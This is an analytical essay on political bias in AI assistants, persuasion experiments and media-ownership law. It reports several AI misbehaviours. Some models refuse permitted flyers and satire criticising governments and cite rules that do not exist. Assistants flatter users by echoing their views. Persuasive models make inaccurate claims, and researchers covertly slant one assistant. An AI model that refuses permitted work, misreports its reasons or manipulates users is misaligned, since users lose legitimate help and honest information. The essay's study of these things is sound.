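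Some of this must be real change, because xAI has adjusted Grok repeatedly. But the tests also differ in method, and how researchers ask a question can determine the answer. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues showed this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), using the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz. Most earlier studies had forced models to pick one of the quiz's options. When the team stopped forcing a choice, the models often gave different answers. Answers also changed with the wording of the instruction that forced a choice, with small rewordings of the statements, and when the models could respond in their own words. Brookings also pressed reluctant chatbots to choose, so its scores partly reflect how chatbots behave under pressure that few users apply.

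A score for slant also needs a neutral point, and there are several reasonable candidates. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 58% of Americans wanted higher tax rates on household incomes above $400,000. An assistant that answers yes to the question about taxing the wealthy therefore agrees with most Americans, but is left of the midpoint between the two parties. In the Netherlands or Sweden, the same answer might be unremarkable. Hall accepts that contested political questions have no ground truth and thinks the public's perception should set the neutral point. That choice is democratic, but it makes the neutral point depend on current opinion in one country. Anthropic's paired requests avoid this problem by comparing a model's two answers with each other, but they don't measure defaults.

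Researchers can measure viewpoint concentration among assistants without settling what neutrality is, because the distances between assistants' scores don't depend on the neutral point. If two assistants score 3 and 4 points left of a reference point, moving that point by 2 changes both scores but leaves them 1 point apart. The choice of questions matters more, because assistants may give similar answers about taxes and different ones about policing. Sakhawat and colleagues found that companies' closed models were much more progressive on cultural questions than models anyone can download, and concluded that one left–right score isn't enough.

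Tests also go out of date quickly. Before the 2026 US midterms, Anthropic described how it continued to train and test Claude for political balance. But Momentic lists two models released in October alone, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, and independent researchers don't appear to have published slant scores for either. The best evidence on late-2026 assistants therefore still comes from tests of earlier models.

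### Requests to criticise governments

A left–right scale does not measure how readily AI models help users criticize leaders and governments. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions with funding from Meta, tested this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). It asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments, using the interfaces that businesses use. The models refused 14% of requests about places that permit criticism, such as Japan, Chile and Britain, and 34% of requests about places that punish it, such as China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand.

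The Board sent its questions from Australia, where criticising the Thai king is legal. Gemini 3 Pro still declined to write a flyer criticising him, citing Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Replies from other models cited a policy against criticising named leaders, but the same models wrote the flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. A model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable, so these explanations are not evidence of real company rules.

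The Board also asked the models whether people should support or protest against each government. When models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments and to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, usually because of the danger. That advice could be sensible for someone living in a restrictive country, such as a student in Bangkok, but it makes little sense for a student in Brisbane.

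The Board could not tell whether the pattern came from training data, caution about legal risk or deliberate restrictions, and it used only a small number of prompts. Its averages also pool models that may behave quite differently. The result still matters for pluralism because businesses and governments build on these models, and a model's refusals can spread to every product that uses it.

An assistant's stance can also depend on the language of the question. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study that American academics published in *Nature* in May. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence the models, but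 state media make up much of the text in some languages. One assistant can therefore have different default stances for different publics, which an audit only in English would miss.

### Voting advice in the Netherlands

Before the general election of October 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority gave four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat) the views of imaginary voters and asked which party suited each voter. It drew these views from the parties' positions in two established Dutch voting guides, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, so it knew which party each voter matched.

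The chatbots put either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first in 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. The chatbots almost never put the Christian Democrats first, even for voters whose views matched that party's programme exactly. The party went on to win 18 of the 150 seats. The regulator called the advice "unreliable and clearly biased" and told people not to use chatbots to decide how to vote.

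Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025), in *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"*, object that Europe's partisan newspapers and talk shows tell people how to vote, and nobody requires them to be neutral. They ask why a chatbot should meet a stricter standard, and how a regulator would measure neutrality impartially. They prefer many models with different outlooks, including open-source ones, to an official definition of balance. They also worry about what a less liberal government could do with the same powers, noting that a Turkish court partly blocked Grok in July 2025 for insulting President Erdoğan.

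The objection is a good argument against a general duty of neutrality, although European states do require balance from broadcasters, as Moldova did from NIT. It is weaker against the Dutch test. A newspaper that endorses a party is stating its own opinion, but a chatbot that names the party matching a voter's opinions is making a factual claim, and for the Christian Democrats' voters that claim was wrong. A regulator can check this without deciding what neutrality means, provided it accepts the two voting guides as the standard. However, whoever writes a voting guide also chooses which issues count.

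This pattern probably reflects how well known the parties are rather than deliberate favouritism. The PVV and GroenLinks–PvdA probably appear in far more of the text about Dutch politics than smaller parties do, and a model with little information about the others will pick the best-known party on the relevant side of the spectrum. This would disadvantage a new party whatever its politics, and protecting newcomers has always been a concern of media pluralism law.

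### Moral questions

Researchers have tested moral defaults less often than political ones. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues gave 28 models 1,367 short dilemmas, each with two possible actions. About half, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, had an obvious answer, and most models chose it. On the ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie, most models did not clearly favor either action. But some did, and the commercial models tended to favor the same one. The study used a forced-choice format, and companies have long since replaced all 28 models, so the finding needs to be replicated.

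Wording affects moral answers at least as much as political ones. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared four models with a sample of Americans in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Such a model may advise a user against reporting a colleague if asked "Should I report her?" and against keeping quiet if asked "Should I keep quiet?" The models' answers also favoured inaction more strongly than people's did, and the researchers traced both biases to post-training. A shared bias towards inaction wouldn't show up on any political quiz, but it could matter more in ordinary life than a view about tariffs.

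Models diverge more when a request forces them to trade one value against another. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote more than 300,000 such requests and put them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models differed substantially in over 70,000 cases. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, so this is partly a company testing its own models. The requests were also designed to provoke disagreement, and everyday questions may produce less of it.

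### How much companies' models resemble each other

The best-known evidence that models give similar answers is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang, Chai and colleagues. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, each with many possible good answers. They had each model answer a sample of these requests 50 times, then compared numerical representations of the answers' meanings. Answers from different companies' models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 means practically identical. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all of the 1,250 metaphors were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

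This finding is remarkable, but it is weak evidence about politics because few of the requests concerned contested questions. The similarity measure can also mislead on such questions. "The death penalty should be abolished" and "the death penalty should be retained" are opposites, but they may get a high similarity score because they share a subject and most of their words. The study does show that competing companies can produce similar outputs without a common owner, probably because they train on overlapping text, use similar methods and sometimes learn from each other's outputs.

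*IssueBench* (2025), by Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, measures stances more directly. They combined 3,900 templates from real requests for writing help, such as with a blog post or a speech, with 212 political issues to make about 2.5 million prompts, and recorded whether each model's text favoured or opposed the issue. The models had consistent leanings, which were very similar across companies. On the issues for which the researchers had polling data, the models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. Because the prompts resemble real use and force no choice, this is the strongest evidence so far that assistants share default stances.

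The market shares show that Americans have few assistant companies to choose from, and these results suggest that they have even fewer distinct viewpoints. But ChatGPT and Gemini, which together get 81% of visits to the seven largest assistants, come from the two companies that raters placed furthest apart in how strongly their models leaned left. Counting them as one viewpoint because both lean left would exaggerate the concentration, much like counting all the newspapers that endorse the same party as one newspaper.

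## Do assistants change what their users think?

Shared default stances matter much less if an assistant's answers don't change people's opinions. Many experiments show that AI can persuade, but most didn't test a default stance. In some, researchers told a model to argue for a position as persuasively as it could. In others, they gave a model a political slant and hid it from users. Only a few have tested the effect of talking to an ordinary assistant that nobody has told to take a side.

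### Assistants told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models that argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. They moved about 9 points towards the model's side compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive mix of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

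Models persuaded people mainly by making a lot of factual claims. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. But the claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive, and in the most persuasive setups about 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. A company could therefore make its assistant noticeably more persuasive in an update without changing its politics. Smaller developers can also build persuasive models. The researchers trained a small open-source model to be as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o, though it doesn't have ChatGPT's audience.

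People's preferences between well-known politicians are harder to change. In 2024, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, with the largest rise among people who had opposed that candidate. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits, probably because fewer people had firm opinions about the measure.

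Since then, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has compared models with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the models more persuasive. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used real British petitions to test behaviour as well as attitudes. There is now little doubt that models can persuade people. But in all these experiments the model was trying to persuade, which OpenAI and Anthropic tell their assistants not to do on political questions unless a user asks.

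### Assistants with a hidden slant

An early experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), used a writing assistant instead of a chatbot. About 1,500 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey shifted toward that side.

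In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant, without telling them which. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points. Participants who recognised the slant were no less affected by it.

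The other task covered obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Most participants began by asking what the subject was. People often use assistants this way, and someone who has never heard of a subject has no opinion on it to defend. However, the sample was small, and the researchers measured opinions only immediately after the conversation.

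*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the most realistic test so far. The researchers built an assistant that ran on models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, and 3,160 American voters used it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly set some participants' assistants to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants kept the unmodified assistant, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

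The openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034, or a twentieth of a point. The confidence interval for the smaller figure just touches zero, and the weekly surveys showed no effect.

One reason is that basic income seldom came up. The assistant mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen. But rarity doesn't explain everything, because the effect was also small among the people hidden persuasion reached. It raised the share of people who got at least one slanted conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those people, only a fifth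 of the effect of open persuasion. A couple of sentences about basic income in an answer about household budgets are much less persuasive than a whole conversation on the subject.

Participants also rated the covertly slanted assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although these differences were small. Cruder attempts at persuasion are easier to notice. In May 2025, for example, Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball.

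These results are reassuring about a secret campaign on a single policy, but less so about a general political lean, which could affect every answer about taxes, policing or abortion, including long answers to direct questions. Velez and colleagues reply that a broad slant would also give outside auditors more chances to detect it. That is true, but detection wouldn't undo the slant's effect on people who had already read the answers.

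### Ordinary assistants

The best test of default stances is an experiment by Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They first measured where 43 models stood on different issues, then picked the most conservative and most liberal ones on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. 1,523 Americans then considered a proposal on each issue, usually after a three-minute conversation with one of these models. Some models were told to argue for a side, while others were told to stay on topic but otherwise behaved as usual.

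Models that argued for a side shifted people's views by 10.6 percentage points more than models that behaved as usual, which had no detectable effect (an estimated −0.2 points). One likely reason is that ordinary answers are fairly balanced even when a model leans left on a quiz. When the same researchers put real users' political questions to five newer models, a panel of AI judges classed 64% to 80% of each model's answers as neutral.

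The researchers detected no effect, but their confidence interval doesn't rule one out. They report the interval as odds ratios, and its upper end corresponds to roughly 1.4 percentage points if converted at the same rate as their other results. An effect of that size from one short conversation would be comparable to that of a campaign advertisement.

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), an older experiment, did find an effect. In it, 695 registered voters discussed Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, while another 240 wrote down their own thoughts. The models had no instructions to persuade, but their answers favoured Biden. On a scale from 0 (fully for Trump) to 100 (fully for Biden), the average participant moved from 50.8 to 52.4. Compared with the writing group, the effect was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. This is not far above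 the upper limit in the newer study, so the two conflict less than they first appear to. The models have also changed since, and the preference for Biden was unusually strong, with 16 of 18 models choosing him in all 100 simulated votes.

Assistants can also influence people through answers that don't seem political. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had people read about events such as the Seattle General Strike of 1919. Digital Watch's *How AI training data is influencing what users believe* reports that, of the 1,912 participants, those who read GPT-4o's default summaries came away with more liberal opinions than those who read Wikipedia. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, Karell called the effects "modest" but thought they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts.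 The experiment didn't follow participants long enough to test this.

There is very little other evidence on ordinary assistants, and no published field experiment appears to have measured how using one for months affects people's politics. The experiment on basic income can't measure an ordinary assistant's effect because it used the unmodified assistant as its baseline. If that assistant made everyone slightly more liberal, the comparison would not show it. To measure that effect, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different unmodified assistants, or to none, and survey them for months.

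### Comparison with Fox News

Economists have better evidence about partisan television. Fox News launched in October 1996, and by 2000 only some local cable companies carried it. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared voting in towns with and without the channel. They found that Fox raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that had it.

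That sounds small, but most people in those towns didn't watch Fox, and many who did were already Republicans. DellaVigna and Kaplan therefore also calculated a persuasion rate, which in simplified form is:

Persuasion rate = (change in vote share ÷ change in audience share) ÷ share of the audience not already on that side

Suppose a new channel attracts 5% of a town's voters, half of whom would have voted Republican anyway, and the Republican vote rises by 0.5 points. The channel could have won over only the other half of its viewers, who make up 2.5% of voters, so the half-point rise means it persuaded 20% of them (0.5 ÷ 2.5). For Fox, estimates of this share ranged from 3% to 28%, depending on how the researchers defined the audience.

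Gregory Martin, who also studied Sinclair, and Ali Yurukoglu used a different natural experiment in cable television in *Bias in Cable News* (2017). People watch a channel slightly more when it has a low number, and Fox's number varied from place to place for reasons unrelated to politics. Watching Fox for an extra two and a half minutes a week because of its channel number raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points. Their model of how viewers' opinions change over time suggests that by 2008 Fox was adding more than six points to the Republican vote share, though this estimate depends on many more assumptions.

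The 9 points from the British experiments and the half point from Fox measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that AI is many times more powerful. The British experiments measured agreement on a scale, and a person who moves from 20 to 29 still disagrees and would probably vote the same way. The British figure is an average over people whom researchers had paid to discuss politics, while the Fox figure covers whole towns, including people who never watched. The Fox studies also counted votes cast after months or years in which viewers heard from rival channels, neighbours and both parties.

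Suppose a conversation with a persuasive assistant moves people by 10 points on the agreement scale, a fifth of the public has one, and 40% of the effect remains on election day. The average shift across the public is then 10 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.8 points. The change in votes could be smaller or larger, depending on how many people are close to undecided. If the survey in the basic income experiment had been a referendum, the open conversation would have moved the vote by 21 percentage points, and eight weeks of hidden persuasion would have moved the same participants' vote by 1.

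Experiments on campaign advertising are more comparable to the AI studies because they also measure opinions right after exposure. Aldahoul and colleagues cite average effects on vote choice of 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race and 2.3 points in lower-level races in 2018. A model told to argue for a side appears to persuade people more than the average advertisement does, but nobody has shown this for an ordinary assistant.

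### Fading effects and other sources

Hackenburg and colleagues report that people in the British study retained 36% to 42% of the initial change in their views a month after talking to GPT-4o. In the experiment on Harris and Trump, about a third remained. That is a lot for one short conversation, though most of the effect had faded.

Repeated exposure could make up for the fading of an assistant's effect, as it may have done for Fox News. Of the experiments here, only the one on basic income tested this over weeks, and it found no sign that the effect grew. However, its participants averaged only two or three conversations that mentioned the subject.

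So far, experiments don't support the idea that people who follow plenty of other news are harder to influence, although Prat's media power index gives a source less power when its users divide their attention. Aldahoul and colleagues found no difference between people who used many news sources and people who used few. In the 2024 experiment by Potter and colleagues, people who followed political news moved 1.4 points towards Biden and people who didn't moved 2.1, and both shifts were statistically significant. But these studies measured opinions before newspapers or friends could counter what the chatbot had said, so other sources may still undo some of the effect later.

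Politics is also a small part of what people discuss with assistants. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, five weeks before the midterms, touched on politics, policy or social issues. Only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for advice on whom to vote for. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 89.5% of users' political messages were about practical tasks such as finding information, writing and processing documents. The political share was higher where the media and the internet were less free. If assistants have a large influence anywhere, it may be in countries where people have few other places to ask.

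### Assistants that agree with their users

An assistant can tell each user what that user already thinks, whereas a television channel broadcasts the same programme to everyone. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, gave five early models 333 statements of opinion about topics such as abortion and climate change. On average, the models agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that newer chatbots still leaned towards the user's stated position on average across 30 tasks.

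How far this weakens a default stance depends on how much the assistant adapts. In a simple model, m is the degree of adaptation, from 0 to 1:

Stance of the answer = (1 − m) × default stance + m × user's view

Suppose a scale runs from negative numbers for left-wing views to positive numbers for right-wing ones, and the default is −4. With m at 0, everyone gets an answer at −4, just as a broadcaster's audience all gets the same content. With m at 0.5, a left-wing user at −8 gets an answer at −6, and a right-wing user at +8 gets one at +2. The average answer moves from −4 to −2, but the left-wing user now gets an answer further left than the default, and the right-wing user gets one on the right.

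Real assistants adapt more on some subjects than on others. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a model by taking each side of a question in turn. The model agreed almost every time with both tea drinkers and coffee drinkers. On vegetarianism it agreed with one side 85% of the time and never with the other, and it consistently maintained that the Earth is round. The models that discussed Biden and Trump fell in between, favouring Biden with both candidates' supporters but more strongly with his own. So a model's tendency to agree with users can soften its political default without necessarily removing it.

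Assistants that remember their users may adapt to them more. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models tended to agree more with users they had information about, but mirrored users' political views more only when they could infer those views correctly. Companies also have a commercial reason to allow this. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which users trusted and preferred chatbots that flattered them.

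If left-wing users became surer of their views and right-wing users became surer of theirs, most persuasion experiments would not detect the change, because they measure whether people move towards the model's side and the average would stay the same. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared chatbots that opposed, reinforced or balanced the user's opinion. Among its 83 participants, 59% changed their opinion after talking to the opposing chatbot, 33% after the reinforcing one and 31% after the balanced one. With so few participants, only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant.

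## Where does the comparison with media owners hold, and where does it fail?

Legislators limited media ownership without waiting for proof that a proprietor had swung an election, so the weak evidence on ordinary assistants does not settle whether to limit them too. Written out, the argument for doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Concentrated power over public opinion endangers self-government.
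2. Democracies may limit media ownership because the limits reduce that power.
3. A few AI assistants have comparable power.
4. Companies exercise it through their assistants' default stances.
5. Democracies may therefore limit AI assistants in similar ways.

### Is concentrated influence dangerous if nobody abuses it?

Someone who rejects premise 1 can say that changing people's minds does no harm if the reasons are good. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* points out that an assistant that never changed anyone's mind would have to avoid good arguments. If voters move towards Biden after talking to a chatbot, that alone isn't evidence of bias. The chatbot is at fault if it manipulated them, for example by leaving out important information or perspectives.

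That seems right about persuasion, but the public can lose something even when every answer is true. Dragomir gives the example of a user who asks what parliament passed yesterday. An assistant could summarise the law correctly but cite only a government press release, so the user would see no independent reporting or opposition reaction. If most people relied on that answer, few would be able to notice what it left out.

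Opponents of an FCC rule pointed out a weakness in premise 2 around 1970. The rule restricted how many broadcasting stations one company could own in the same place, and they objected that nobody had shown that ten or fifteen more owners in New York would add any new viewpoints. The FCC didn't answer this objection in its order, *In the Matter of Amendment of Sections 73.35, 73.240*. It replied that it did not feel competent to call any number of outlets "enough", and that it wanted as many separate owners as technology allowed.

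The research on newspapers and on Sinclair suggests a better reply, that ownership limits reduce the damage done by the few owners who impose their politics. On this defense, the limits protect the public from a bad owner but don't guarantee a variety of views, and the same would be true of ownership limits for assistants.

### Do assistants have comparable power?

Only one person in ten uses a chatbot for news each week, and the best experiment on ordinary assistants detected no effect on users' opinions. On that evidence, AI companies have less power over opinion than a large broadcaster does. Seipp, however, distinguishes opinion power over individual citizens from power over newsrooms and over the media system. In *Generative AI and Democracy*, a study for the Council of Europe, Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues (2026) are particularly concerned that control of infrastructure by a handful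 of technology companies could threaten the independence of the press.

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) estimates that combining the outlets of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery under one owner would raise US media concentration by 9.9%. It estimates a rise of 33.3% if Americans divided their attention among news sources in proportion to how often Google's AI summaries cite them. The second figure is hypothetical, and people rarely click the links in these summaries. Premise 3 is a reasonable forecast, but it does not yet describe most countries.

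Assistants also make opposing views easier to get. In a city with one daily paper, a reader who wanted the other side had to find another publication, whereas someone using ChatGPT can type "What would a libertarian say?" and get an answer in seconds. Anthropic's tests suggest that most leading models argue either side about equally well. This easy access to opposing views is probably the best reason to worry less about assistants than about newspapers.

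But users have to suspect that something is missing before they ask for it, and OpenAI's model answer on taxing the wealthy gives a newcomer no hint of the libertarian argument. *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks democracy needs "unanticipated, unchosen exposures to diverse topics and ideas". An argument that appears only on request doesn't provide that kind of exposure. The option of asking gives much more protection to people who already know the debate than to people who don't.

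### Who chose the default?

A newspaper owner can choose an editorial line, whereas an assistant may pick up its default stance from data that nobody selected for its politics. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the training data of open-source models and found more left-leaning than right-leaning material in every dataset. The stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' own, and in most cases the correlation was already there before post-training.

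Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached the opposite conclusion about attitudes to countries. They compared seven models before and after post-training, using short scenarios such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft that had crossed its border. The models chose which country had acted more justifiably, and Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles to cancel out any preference for the victim. Before post-training, Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to neutral on China. Afterwards, the odds of it choosing China were about 18 to 1.

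Six of the seven models shifted in the direction expected from their makers' home region. The three Western ones, for example, moved against China. If the directions were random, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight. The models were also small, and Bladon and Bent accept that the earlier versions may have had preferences that a forced choice didn't reveal.

Both studies could be right, since a model may pick up a left–right lean from the web and acquire its views about countries later. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) also found that bias came from both pretraining and later training. Pretraining accounted for much of what it calls deep bias, which later training hardly changed, while shallow bias grew at every later stage.

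The origin of a default matters less once a company knows about it. A company that has measured a lean in its model, could reduce it and releases the model anyway is responsible for that lean, much as an heir who keeps the family newspaper's editor is responsible for the paper's slant. Dragomir describes alignment, the work of shaping how a model behaves, as "infrastructural editorial power". It influences what an assistant says, refuses to say, emphasises and treats as authoritative. He adds that alignment teams differ from newsroom editors because they don't commission reporting or follow journalistic codes.

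Abiri and Towfigh think there is "no editorial gate to regulate and no discrete decision to review". In their account, companies train models on text that mostly reflects the majority's culture. Training turns the text into billions of numbers that nobody can trace back to a source. Alignment then changes the model's output but not what it learned from the text. Minority ways of thinking are absorbed into the model instead of censored, but they remain deviations from its default. For example, a religious school that uses AI to help with its curriculum also brings in secular Western assumptions.

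On this view, neither of the usual legal protections for diversity works. Nobody has stopped minorities from speaking, so free speech law gives them no remedy. Media regulation doesn't help because it covers the choices of identifiable editors, and no editor turned their article down. Abiri and Towfigh want the law to regulate training, including how developers choose data, align models and design them. One technique they mention connects a general model to smaller ones, each trained on the knowledge and norms of a particular community.

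This account overstates the problem for ordinary party politics. OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Claude's constitution contain decisions that an official could read and review, and Bladon and Bent's results suggest that post-training can create a preference as well as hide one. Abiri and Towfigh are more convincing about traditions that have produced little text online. An instruction to treat Democrats and Republicans equally can work because the model has learned from a great deal of writing by both. The same instruction would achieve much less for the ethics of a small religious community. Premise 4 therefore holds for defaults that companies have noticed and can change, but not for those nobody has looked for.

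### A different edition for every reader

A newspaper prints the same editorial for all its readers, while an assistant can adjust its answer to each user. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates two ways this happens. When a user states an opinion, the model may echo it. When a user mentions only an identity, the model has to infer what such people think and may rely on a stereotype. Giving a model a different persona changed its starting position but had less effect on how it responded to a user's opinion or identity. A company could therefore correct its assistant's default position and still have an assistant that shifts its answers toward what each user seems to believe.

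Users may not notice when an assistant adjusts its answers to their politics. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) examines how ChatGPT's answers differ when it has inferred a person's politics and carries this into later conversations.

If an assistant repeats each user's own opinions back to them, its company isn't imposing one line on the public, and this part of the comparison with a press baron fails. The company still decides how far the assistant adapts. The answers are also harder for others to dispute. Opponents of an editorial in *Bild* can read it and respond the next day, but they never see the millions of answers an assistant gives in private, and an ownership limit would not change that.

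### Do similar rules follow?

Gilad Abiri's *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2024) makes a detailed case for applying media policy to assistants. Abiri sees chatbots as the next step after search engines and social networks. All three depend on algorithms and huge amounts of data, a few global companies control them, and they take over decisions that local editors used to make. He calls this loss of local influence the "bypass effect". He wants regulators to go beyond risk assessments and create institutions that deserve the public's trust. His suggestions include more competition, a duty of loyalty to users, and a role for local organisations in setting the rules for what assistants say.

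Abiri preferred the Digital Services Act to the AI Act as a model because its duties increase with a service's reach. He thought then that the Digital Services Act probably didn't cover generative AI, but the Commission has since applied it to ChatGPT. In 2024 he already wanted companies to train regional versions of their models on local material, which goes well beyond traditional media regulation, so his later essay with Towfigh is less of a reversal than it seems.

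Ownership law is based on the assumption that more independent voices are better, but Abiri worries about what those voices would say if they were AI assistants. Small ideological social networks struggle because people want to be where everyone else is. Once a company has trained an assistant, its usefulness doesn't depend on how many other people use it, so a "Republican AI" and a "Democratic AI" are both feasible. Abiri customised ChatGPT to express the beliefs of Trump's supporters, and it told him that Trump had won the 2020 election. Many such assistants would satisfy an ownership rule but could still leave citizens without shared facts.

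When independent companies' assistants instead take similar stances, common training data and methods may not be the only cause. Stucke (2025), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas*, points to search engines, which assistants need to answer questions about recent events. A few days after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, Stucke asked two assistants to compare the killing with the assassinations of the 1960s. Google's Gemini, which used Google's search engine, wrote eight paragraphs, while Meta's assistant wrote two sentences and advised him to check the news.

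Google has about 90% of the search market outside China and receives nine times as many queries a day as its rivals combined. Stucke argues that competing assistants must therefore use Google's results or fall behind. If he is right, assistants from different companies may draw on the same pages, though they could still interpret them differently. Splitting up an assistant's maker would not give its rivals another search index, so a competition authority would have to deal with Google's position in search.

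### Three companies with one stance, or one company with five

Suppose three independent companies in one country each have a third of the public's attention, and their assistants all take the same stance on every contested question. In another country, a single company has the whole market, but its assistant fairly presents five positions on each question and gives them equal weight.

| | Three companies, same stance | One company, five positions |
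|---|---|---|
| Effective number of owners | 3 | 1 |
| Effective number of viewpoints | 1 | 5 |

People in the second country encounter more views, but ownership law would favour the first. The FCC's aim of having as many owners as possible clearly favours the first country. If Germany's 30% threshold covered assistants, all four companies would be presumed to have dominant opinion power, since even a one-third share is more than 30%.

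British judges considered a similar problem after the satellite broadcaster BSkyB bought 17.9% of its rival ITV. The law required regulators to treat the two as having one controller, but the Competition Commission saw no threat to plurality because BSkyB had only limited influence over ITV. A specialist tribunal held that only the number of controllers mattered. In January 2010 the Court of Appeal sided with the Commission on this point, although BSkyB still had to sell most of its shares on competition grounds (Prosser, *Court of Appeal Upholds Decision to Force BSkyB to Sell Shares*, 2010). The judges wanted regulators to count one controller and then consider "the actual extent of the control exercised and exercisable" (quoted in Competition Law Blog, *Public interest mergers*, 2010).

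On that reasoning, the single AI company would get some credit for its assistant's fairness, but the word "exercisable" would count heavily against it. When News Corp (2011) wanted to buy the rest of Sky, it argued that broadcasting rules and a culture of editorial independence would protect the range of views inside the merged company. This argument obviously served its interests, but Sky News did have a legal duty of impartiality and journalists who could object to interference. The AI company could reduce five positions to one in an update, without having to persuade a newsroom.

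The second country is more plural today, but the first is safer from a single owner using an assistant the way Sinclair used its stations. How much safer depends on why the three assistants agree. If they agree by coincidence, any one of the companies could change its assistant's answers and give users an alternative. If they agree because they rely on the same data and search results, a change in those could shift all three at once. An ownership limit could stop one of the companies from buying the others, but it couldn't make their assistants' answers differ.

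## What would a pluralism measure for assistants count?

To find out whether three assistants offer the public different views or the same one, someone has to study their answers as well as the companies. A full measure would need seven kinds of data, and no single organisation holds them all.

| What to measure | Data it needs | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Attention share on public questions | How many such questions each assistant gets, and which other sources its users follow | AI companies have the logs, and researchers can run surveys |
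| Default stance | Repeated answers to a fixed bank of issues | Anyone can collect the answers, but only the companies know exactly which version of a model wrote them |
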